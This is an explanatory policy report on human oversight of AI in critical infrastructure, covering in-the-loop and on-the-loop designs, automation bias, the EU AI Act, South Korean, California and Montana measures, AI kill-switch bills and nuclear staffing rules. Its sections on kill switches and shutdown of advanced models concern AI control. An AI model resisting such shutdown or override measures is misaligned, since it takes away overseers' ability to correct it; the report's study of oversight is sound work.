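# Keeping humans in control of AI in critical industries: requirements, incentives and the case for and against them

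## What it means to keep a person in control of an industrial AI system

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and chemical plants. The companies that run them have automated parts of the work for decades. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, search records, monitor cameras, propose actions to staff and, in a few plants, operate the equipment. Governments have begun to ask whether the law should keep people in control of these AI systems. They could require a person to check the AI's output, set a safety outcome and let companies decide how to staff the work, or offer financial incentives for good supervision. Much depends on what "in control" means, and engineers, lawyers and legislators use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

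### Advice and direct control

In most of the documented uses from 2025 and 2026, the AI system gives a person information or a proposal, and the person acts. At Diablo Canyon, California's only remaining nuclear power plant, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) brought in a tool that searches millions of pages of technical reports and regulations. A PG&E vice president told The Markup that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches (*For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*, 2025). She called the tool a "copilot" and explicitly not a "decision-maker". If it finds nothing, workers go back to the databases and paper files. Its maker, Atomic Canyon, has since offered a similar assistant to the whole US nuclear fleet, according to World Nuclear News (*Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). The assistant's six-month pilot included Constellation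 Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

In wildfire detection, AI systems flag possible fires and people then check them. In March 2026, an AI system flagged possible smoke on a camera feed from a national forest in Arizona. Human analysts checked that it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and its largest electric utility. Firefighters contained the blaze before it passed 7 acres, as Pineda and Peterson (2026) reported in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*. PG&E's analysts also verify alerts before dispatching crews, according to Scientific American.

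Grid operators are moving in the same direction, though they describe it carefully. California's grid operator has added generative and agentic AI (software that writes text and carries out multi-step tasks) to the system its staff use to review power outages, according to Distributech's *Here, at last*, an industry conference session description. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer at PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, listed outage planning, forecasting and operator training among the possible uses. He added, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

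Under direct control, the system's output moves equipment with no person in between. The clearest recent case is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents run the unit that strips acid gases out of raw natural gas. The supplier, Yokogawa, trained them by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward) in a simulator of the plant. It then checked their reliability, connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the old safety functions still applied, and expanded their control in three phases. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened manually significantly less often. These are the company's own early figures, from an evaluation still under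 way.

Direct control is also much older than AI. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026), in its analysis of a bill called the *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act*, pointed to automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they sense a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears. Some gas valves shut themselves in an earthquake. Nobody approves each of these actions, and the committee warned that a broadly worded rule about automated decisions would cover them too. The distinction between advice and control is therefore not the same as the one between AI and ordinary automation, and a legislator has to decide which of the two to base a rule on.

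### In, on and out of the loop

The distinctions that follow use one example, a transmission line that is about to carry more power than it safely can. An operator in the control room can relieve the line by switching, which means opening or closing breakers or reconfiguring a substation so that the power takes another path. An AI system computes possible switching actions and shows them to the operator.

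This is close to existing practice. The European grid operator TenneT developed GridOptions to deal with overloads expected the next day, and *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the first decision support tool for such switching to reach real control rooms. GridOptions is a more conventional program than the Fadhili agents. It combines dynamic programming, a standard method for optimising a sequence of steps, with rules of thumb from grid engineering, according to *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026). Replacing it with a learned model would not change the operator's position.

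With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot carry out an action, such as switching a breaker, until a person approves it. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the breaker switches unless the operator stops it. With the **human out of the loop**, the system acts without routine human involvement. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) describes a version of this for critical infrastructure in which the system still has fallback mechanisms and stays within safety limits that people set beforehand.

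Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person in the loop differs in kind from having a person on the loop because the two play different causal roles. A process with a person in the loop can't produce a decision without that person's contribution, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs without them. The paper illustrates this with two adjacent levels of a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The two screens in the control room might look almost identical, but if the operator is too busy with a phone call to respond, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

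Baum and Laux also separate three ways of being on the loop, according to when the person can act. An operator may watch in real time and stop a switching action before it takes effect. An engineer may review the logs each week and adjust the system, which affects only future actions. Or someone may set the permitted actions in advance, for instance by barring the AI from certain substations, and revise those limits with experience. Only real-time watching allows a person to intervene in a particular decision. Setting limits in advance may be the only form that works when the AI acts too fast for a person to watch.

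A single label, such as "human in the loop", rarely describes a whole installation. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. In a grid control room, the same operator may approve tomorrow's switching plan, watch an automatic voltage adjustment, and have no part in a recloser's operation. A law that requires "a human in the loop" of a power grid therefore has to specify which decisions the requirement covers.

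### Oversight, review and control

Human oversight is the general term for people monitoring, correcting, overriding or stopping an AI system in use. A person overrides a system by rejecting or changing what it proposes or does. Human review is a narrower term for a person examining one particular output or proposed action. The California bill, as introduced in February 2026, required every utility with an automated decision system to maintain a process by which qualified staff could override or change its output. For high-risk systems, including any that issue or prioritise switching actions, a person also had to review and approve the outcome. A utility could meet the override duty with one well-placed engineer who intervenes twice a year, but under the approval duty a person would have to act every time.

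Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. They reject the idea that approval is the stronger form of oversight because it happens more often. An operator who clicks "approve" on every switching proposal without judging any of them is in the loop, because the breaker waits for the click, but is not overseeing the system. A colleague who approves nothing but understands the system, watches it and can halt it may protect the public better. That colleague is useful even when nothing goes wrong, because they could have stopped a bad action. The European Union's AI Act requires people to "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux interpret as requiring someone like this colleague.

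The same employee often has to both approve decisions and oversee the process. Baum and Laux allow for this but expect it to cause trouble, because someone whose approvals keep the process moving becomes part of it and finds it harder to step back and judge it. They propose a second layer of oversight, in which someone independent of the control room looks at patterns across many decisions.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for when people or technical limits act before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for when people review what happened afterwards or govern from above the operational level. The operator's stop button and any limits in the software are therefore control, while the monthly audit of switching logs, the reporting of near misses and liability for damage are oversight. Baum and Laux use the terms differently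 and call the person at the stop button the model overseer. Manheim and Homewood's distinction is still useful for policy. An auditor who discovers a dangerous pattern cannot prevent a failure unless somebody else has the means to change or stop the system, which is why they hold that preventive oversight always needs control.

The two papers do agree about routine approval. Manheim and Homewood say that having a person approve a decision the computer has in effect already made gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a human in the loop can work, but they want the company to design for it deliberately and justify it for the particular system.

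### What the person is there to do

Legislators who call for a human in the loop seldom specify what that person should do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible reasons for including one, some of them not especially admirable, such as preserving jobs or showing that something has been done. Five of the nine matter most for infrastructure.

The obvious role for a person overseeing an AI system is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan agency whose software accused people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of review, but it suggests that review can prevent many errors and still leave a bad system with a high error rate.

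People also handle situations that the system's designers did not foresee. For example, an operator may know that the switching proposed by the AI is wrong today because a repair crew is working on the line. The software may also fail outright, so the company needs a manual fallback, the ability to switch the AI off and keep the service running under human control.

Someone also has to answer for the decision. Holding a person responsible is fair when they had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. Crootof and colleagues describe a case where that was doubtful, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. A confusing new navigation system had let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or installed the system faced any known consequence. Crootof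 and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow, which refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

Explaining a decision is a separate task from answering for it. After a blackout, regulators and customers want reasons, and an operator who never understood the AI's proposal can only invent them. This is already a practical difficulty for utilities. One expert told Wilden (2026), for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

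The last job is to slow things down. Crootof and colleagues give the example of requiring human approval for individual high-frequency trades. An hour's delay does little harm to a switching plan that takes effect tomorrow and gives people time to reconsider it, but the same delay would defeat the purpose of a recloser.

A rule that serves one of these roles may fail another. A law requiring a named engineer to sign every switching action would settle who is responsible for each action and would slow the process. But if two hundred proposals arrived in a shift, signing them would probably do little to catch errors, and it would take time away from watching the grid. Requiring staff to practise manual operation would prepare them for software failures but would not settle who is responsible for any given action. Crootof and colleagues conclude that unless the rule-maker specifies what role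 the person serves, nobody can later judge whether adding one worked.

### Automation bias and deskilling

A person can formally hold all of these roles yet be unable to perform them. This concern goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", which dealt with industrial processes long before they used machine learning. As Baum and Laux summarise it, automation changes the human's job rather than removing the human, and often makes the remaining work more demanding just when the person has less practice and is less engaged. In the switching example, the software handles the routine overloads and leaves the operator the unusual ones, which come rarely and without warning. Moving the operator from approving the software's actions to monitoring them doesn't make the job easier either, because the operator must stay alert while the software controls the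 grid.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. An operator might approve a harmful switching action because the last three hundred were fine, or overlook an overloaded line because no alarm sounded. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a proposed grid assistant that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low. This helps only with errors that the software can flag as possible. Baum and Laux describe a slower process that such alerts would not address. After long use of a predictive system, people may come to perceive risk in the system's terms, even when they overrule it. An operator may then check every proposal conscientiously and still miss the same risks as the software.

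Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. It happens over years, so it is hard to notice while the machine performs well. The Fadhili announcement reasonably presents the fall in manual intervention as a success, but it also means that operators get less practice at running the unit by hand. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the software vendor OATI, says that today's grid operators often have less institutional experience to draw on than their predecessors, and proposes AI as the way to close the gap. AI may close it, but a manual fallback depends on people who can still do the work, and a company that uses software to make up for a shortage of skill gives its staff fewer chances to acquire that skill.

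### The tools available to governments

Crootof and colleagues show that law already pushes in every direction here: some rules require a human in the loop, while others encourage, discourage or even prohibit one. For critical infrastructure the main tools are these:

- A review mandate is a legal rule that a person must review or approve certain outputs or actions.
- A staffing rule fixes how many people, with what qualifications, must be on duty.
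- A performance-based rule sets the safety result to be reached and leaves the means, including staffing, to the company.
- A financial incentive changes what supervision costs or earns, for instance through liability, insurance premiums or the rates a utility may charge.

Each can fall on the provider, which develops the AI system or puts it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses it in its operations. In the switching example, the deployer is the grid company, which hires and trains the operators and decides how many proposals each one handles. But the provider writes the software, so it has a large say in whether the operator sees the reasons for a proposal and has a workable way to refuse it.

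## What AI laws and bills require

Very little law yet obliges the operator of a power grid or a waterworks to keep a person in control of its AI. The European Union has written the most detailed rules, but the ones for infrastructure start to apply only in December 2027. South Korea has a shorter duty in force. In the United States, California's legislature considered two bills that would have required human approval and enacted neither, while Montana enacted a duty to write a policy. A separate group of proposals, for AI "kill switches", mostly concerns the companies that develop AI. The position in early December 2026 was this:

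| Measure | Who carries the duty | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | People able to understand, override and stop the system | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop or supply high-impact AI | Human management and supervision | In force since January 2026 |
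| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Deployers at critical facilities | A risk management policy | Law since April 2025 |
| California SB 833 | State agencies | Approval before execution, with an exception | Dead |
| California SB 1011 | Mainly gas and electric utilities | Human review under standards from the state regulator | Dead |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI companies | Ability to shut their own models down | Pending in Congress |
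| California executive order on AI | State agencies | Plans for a possible shutdown mechanism | Issued September 2026; no shutdown duty |

### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants, railways or aircraft, though AI built into railways or aircraft can still be high-risk under a second route, based on EU product-safety law.

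In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on how to apply the list. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, draws from them three conditions that a system must meet to fall under the list: it must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The last condition makes the classification depend on the customer, so the same pressure-monitoring software would be high-risk at a designated water company but outside the list at an undesignated one. A designated company doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation and can instead write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract.

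The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a "safety component". Under the draft guidelines, the system has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. Software that only supplies information or improves efficiency doesn't count. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, has since narrowed the definition in the Act itself in a similar way, because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience.

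Oddly, this may exempt AI that controls equipment directly from the oversight duties. The agents at the Fadhili gas plant control equipment, but their purpose is efficiency, and the plant's older safety functions remain in place. If a European gas supplier installed a similar system and the provider described it as optimisation, it would probably not be classed as high-risk, so the oversight duties would not apply. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network would be classed as high-risk, although it doesn't control any equipment.

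The European Commission's examples of which electricity systems are high-risk are hard to reconcile. Its guidance page *Critical Infrastructure* lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It lists as not high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, on the ground that this merely enriches the operator's decision. It also excludes a tool that predicts outages and warns the control centre, partly because a mistaken warning causes no outage. That reasoning is fair for false alarms but doesn't account for missed ones, which automation bias makes more dangerous. The switching assistant in the previous section could be classified either way, since it is meant to relieve an overloaded line but only proposes actions to an operator.

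The examples are also hard to reconcile with the Commission's general position. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose decides whether a use is on the list, and human involvement cannot alter that purpose. A provider may claim an exemption for a system that does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that improves work a person has already completed. The person's role can help to prove that the exemption applies, but requiring human involvement is not enough by itself. Yet several of the grid tools seem to be excluded because an operator stands between the software and the breakers. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act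 authoritatively, so a provider that relies on a favourable example takes some risk.

### Article 14 and the ability to override

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act governs its design. The provider must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Article 14 then sets out what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

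- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These are all abilities, and none of them obliges anyone to examine a particular output before the system acts on it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for AI oversight, Bauer (2026) also reads the Article as requiring only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. In the same Article, the EU's legislators did require human approval for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but not for infrastructure. A deployer generally may not act on a biometric match until at least two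 competent people have separately confirmed it.

If the switching assistant does count as high-risk, Article 14 doesn't specify in advance whether its provider must put the operator in the loop, approving each switch, or may put them on the loop, watching and able to intervene. A regulator might well object to an assistant that switches at once while the operator only watches, because an overload can spread before anybody reacts, but the dispute would be about whether oversight was effective in this control room. A review mandate would make that inquiry unnecessary, but it would also require approval where approval adds nothing.

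The "safe state" requirement is also limited, because stopping the software safely is different from keeping the electricity flowing without it. The Act's article on robustness mentions backup plans as one means a provider may use, but neither that article nor Article 14 requires the grid company to keep staff who can do the switching without the AI. The EU rules therefore provide more clearly for turning the AI off than for a manual fallback.

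### Article 26, the penalties and the new dates

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the grid company, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system endangers people, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work.

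Authority may be the hardest requirement in that list to meet. An operator who needs a manager's permission to reject a switching proposal arguably lacks it, however well trained they are. The Act sets no minimum number of people on shift and no limit on how many alerts one person may handle, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

The Digital Omnibus did relax a related duty on AI literacy. The Act originally obliged all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support staff in becoming so, which is easier to satisfy. Article 26 separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters more for tools outside that class, including the control-room warning tools that the Commission would exclude from it.

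A provider or deployer that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a grid company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum would be €150 million. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, which matters in sectors where a city may own the waterworks and the traffic lights.

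These penalties do not yet apply to the infrastructure category. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU said it delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up their systems for checking compliance, which made the Act harder to comply with than expected.

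The treatment of older systems may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. McCann FitzGerald explains that a system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Industrial control equipment can stay in service for decades, so a private utility that installs a system in late 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to meet Article 14 for it. How long the exemption lasts would depend on whether regulators treat a retrained or replaced model as a significant change, because suppliers update AI models far more often than utilities replace turbines.

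### South Korea's duty of human supervision

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's infrastructure rules. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy supply, drinking water production, and the safe management and operation of nuclear facilities. The EU's Annex III does not name nuclear facilities.

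Korean law requires a business responsible for high-impact AI to have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, keep records, and ensure that people manage and supervise the system. As in the EU, nobody has to approve each output, but the Korean duty is much less specific than the EU's. It binds businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a power company that runs a supplier's tool for its own purposes could count as a "user" and have no such duty. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any.

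### Four types of American bill

US state legislators have mostly written human involvement into bills one sector at a time, and the wording varies widely. Mishal Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (2026) sorts these bills into four types. The least demanding type requires simple human review. A 2025 Virginia law, for instance, requires some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions. Khan warns that under some bills of this type, a cursory look can be enough to avoid the requirements.

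She calls the next type "worker-in-command" because it gives staff the right to reject, modify or override the AI's proposals. Other bills give more weight to the person's own evaluation. One from California would make employers gather independent evidence before acting on an algorithm's recommendation about a worker. The last type reserves certain tasks for people, as an Illinois bill does for nursing assessments and decisions to admit or discharge patients.

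In a grid control room, for example, a simple review rule would be satisfied once an operator had looked at the switching the software proposed. A worker-in-command rule would let the operator refuse it, and a rule on independent evaluation would require the operator to work out the power flows separately before accepting it. If the law reserved switching for people, the software could not make the decision. From the first rule to the last, the burden on the company rises sharply and, in theory, so does the chance that the person notices a mistake. Khan's examples come mostly from health care, employment and education, where a decision can usually wait for a second opinion, but a grid operator does not always have time for one.

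### California's SB 833

The first of California's two infrastructure bills, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, was originally close to an outright ban. Its first version declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing a plan on critical infrastructure, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's texts, *SB 833* (2025). Read literally, that would have barred AI from drafting a maintenance schedule.

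Later versions replaced the ban with a duty on state agencies that run critical infrastructure or control access to it. The agencies had to ensure that humans monitored the AI system in real time, and reviewed and approved any plan or action before the system carried it out. One of these versions made a narrow exception for existing automated systems that were critical to state infrastructure and would be destabilised by a pause for human oversight.

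Amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis from July 2025, then widened the exception. An agency could switch to periodic review if its oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". The exception now covered new systems as well as old ones, and the test changed from whether approval would destabilise a system on which the state depended to whether it would disrupt the operation of the AI. Almost any approval step disrupts software built to act by itself, so an agency that wanted the exception could usually have argued for it. The committee considered this flexibility necessary. Real-time monitoring remained compulsory either way, but the text did not expressly give the person monitoring the system the power to stop it, and it did not require a manual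 fallback.

The bill also required yearly training for oversight staff and a yearly assessment of each system, including any risk of mass casualties or of property damage above $500,000. The agency would send the state's Department of Technology a summary that the public could not obtain under the state's records law. The bill did not cover private utilities such as PG&E.

It is doubtful that agencies would have applied such a duty to themselves well. The committee noted that the Department of Technology had asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said no. The survey used a narrower definition than SB 833, centred on decisions with legal or similar effects on people, but the committee still found the replies difficult to reconcile with the uses of AI it had listed in transport, energy and emergency services.

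Before these amendments, the bill would have required organisations to report serious AI failures in critical infrastructure, within four hours if the danger was urgent and continuing. They would also have had to state, as far as they knew, how effective human oversight had been in detecting or preventing the incident. Industry groups led by TechNet objected that the reports would expose confidential information, and McNerney removed the whole reporting system, partly to avoid conflicts with other bills. The reports might have given legislators field data on whether reviewers catch errors. Without such data, legislators have to rely largely on experiments and accident reports.

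The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 before the exception reached its final form. An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, six weeks after its duties were supposed to begin.

### California's SB 1011

McNerney's second bill, introduced in February 2026, covered the gas and electric utilities that SB 833 had left out. Its first version placed the override and approval duties on the companies and, as Khan notes, barred performance metrics that might pressure workers to accept the AI's recommendations. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026), the May version instead required the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, to write standards by January 2028.

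The standards would have had to require human review and approval of any AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations, and to specify where in the process the review belonged. Utilities would have had to disclose their AI models, identify the jobs affected, consult the unions and file compliance plans. The regulator could have banned any model it found harmful to safe, reliable and affordable service. Publicly owned utilities and local power-buying agencies would have had to adopt policies consistent with the standards. The state expected the work to cost the regulator several hundred thousand dollars a year, which utility customers would have paid.

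This design left the hardest question, which actions need a person's approval, to a specialist body rather than the legislature. That was probably an improvement, because a regulator working case by case could exempt devices such as automatic reclosers, which a statute that names "high-risk" systems in general terms cannot easily do. It also meant delay and uncertainty, since a utility reading the bill in 2026 could not have known what it would have to do in 2028.

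Unions sponsored the bill, and several utilities and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it, in part because they thought its definition of AI still covered decades of ordinary control software. The bill cleared three Senate committees, by 13 votes to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 2. On 28 May, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's request, as LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records, without a vote of the full chamber. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, and unfinished bills do not carry over, so reviving either measure requires a new bill.

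### Montana's deleted clause

Montana came close to requiring a manual fallback, in a law meant mainly to limit regulation. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as introduced, protected the private ownership and use of computing resources against government restriction. It also covered critical infrastructure under the full or partial control of AI. Deployers had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, maintain a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, review the plan every year and test it.

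Legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), a policy newsletter, in effect describes the change as a softening from a shutdown requirement to a paperwork one, because the deployer now needs only a risk management policy. The enacted text, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is a single paragraph. The deployer must develop a reasonable policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It may do so after putting the system into operation, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The paragraph sets no deadline, names no agency to check the policy and doesn't mention a human operator.

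The duty is also narrow, applying only to a "critical" AI system, which is one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it. The Act lists exceptions for many routine tasks but does not define "consequential". A switching assistant might count as critical, depending on how much weight the operator gives its proposals.

The rest of the Act could make it harder to achieve the deleted clause's effect by other means. Any government restriction on the lawful private use of computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, which is the strictest test in US constitutional law. A state agency that wanted to require human approval of an AI's actions might have to show that no milder rule would work. The original bill listed the ability to return critical facilities to human control as a compelling interest, which suggests that its drafters saw no conflict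 between protecting private computing and keeping humans in control.

### Kill switches are a different kind of duty

In 2026 "kill switch" came to refer to a separate set of proposals, prompted by incidents with the most advanced general-purpose models. These proposals concern whether the developer or the state can stop a model everywhere. A law could give them that power without letting an engineer at a power station take back control of one plant, or the reverse.

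The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. No ordinary utility would meet those conditions. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

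The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as filling a gap, since no current law requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 that directs state agencies to advance plans for shutting down advanced models in an emergency, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). Unlike the bill, the order does not yet require a shutoff. It asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

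Critics doubt that anyone has worked out how such powers would operate. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the crudest method, cutting a data centre's electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. Even if they could, backup generators or batteries might keep the data centre running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. In this scenario the electric utility would help stop someone else's AI, which is separate from how it supervises its own.

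If the government ordered a model offline, a utility whose control-room assistant ran on that model would lose the assistant, possibly in the middle of an emergency. The federal bill partly addresses this. It would require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A developer would also have to notify users of a shutdown order "to the extent practicable". But the bill does not require the utility to be able to operate manually, and Montana's legislators deleted the clause that would have required this.

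## What nuclear, aviation, rail and grid rules require of operators

Regulators required people at the controls of dangerous systems long before legislators drafted AI bills. Their rules mostly govern the people rather than the machine's individual outputs. They set how many people must be on duty, what they must know, what they may do without asking a manager, and what a company must prove before it employs fewer of them. The rules for nuclear plants, airliners, freight trains and power grids combine these requirements differently. In the first three industries, companies now argue that automation has made some of these people unnecessary.

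### Nuclear plants

The main US rule on control room staffing, federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the minimum crew for each shift according to how many reactors a site has and how many are running. A site with a single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators, all individually licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of the senior operators must be in the control room at all times.

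The NRC published this rule in July 1983 so that every plant would have enough licensed people to respond to normal and emergency conditions, according to later NRC guidance. It was one of many reforms that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted. More people would not necessarily have corrected the crew's misunderstanding, so the reforms also covered training and put an engineer on shift to help with diagnosis.

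Reactor operators earn their licences under Part 55 of the same regulations by passing a written examination and an operating test, which normally includes a simulator. The licence lasts six years. During that time, operators go through continuous requalification, which includes an operating test every year, and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay active. The shift requirement guards against deskilling, because operators who have been away from the controls can't return just because they once passed an examination.

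A separate rule requires training for staff who don't operate the controls. According to FindLaw's copy, it covers instrument technicians and electrical and mechanical maintenance staff as well as shift supervisors, and the company must base the training on a systematic analysis of each job. In a highly automated plant, instrument technicians may matter as much as operators, since both the software and the crew depend on the sensors these technicians maintain.

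The older nuclear rules also come closer than any others here to requiring a human in the loop. Only licensed people may manipulate the controls, and anyone who uses other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator. The drafters had other workers in mind, but the wording constrains software too. One consequence, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), is that Section 50.54 does not currently allow load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to an outside signal, for example from the grid.

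A newer set of rules, Part 53, does allow it if the plant takes appropriate measures. The NRC published Part 53 on 30 March 2026 as an optional route for advanced reactors, and it took effect on 29 April. According to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026), the pressure for new rules came from the previous licensing process, which dates from 1989. Only two reactors approved under that process have reached commercial operation.

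Part 53 replaces the staffing table with a staffing plan that the company must justify by analysing the work. Under the older rules, a company that wants a smaller crew needs an exemption, and the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* refer applicants to a separate guide for requesting one. Under Part 53, the NRC reviews the plan against the plant's design and the operators' workload. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company must keep to that crew until it has permanently closed the reactor and removed the fuel. The plan must also describe how the crew will get engineering expertise in situations that their procedures and training don't cover, which are situations that few AI bills mention.

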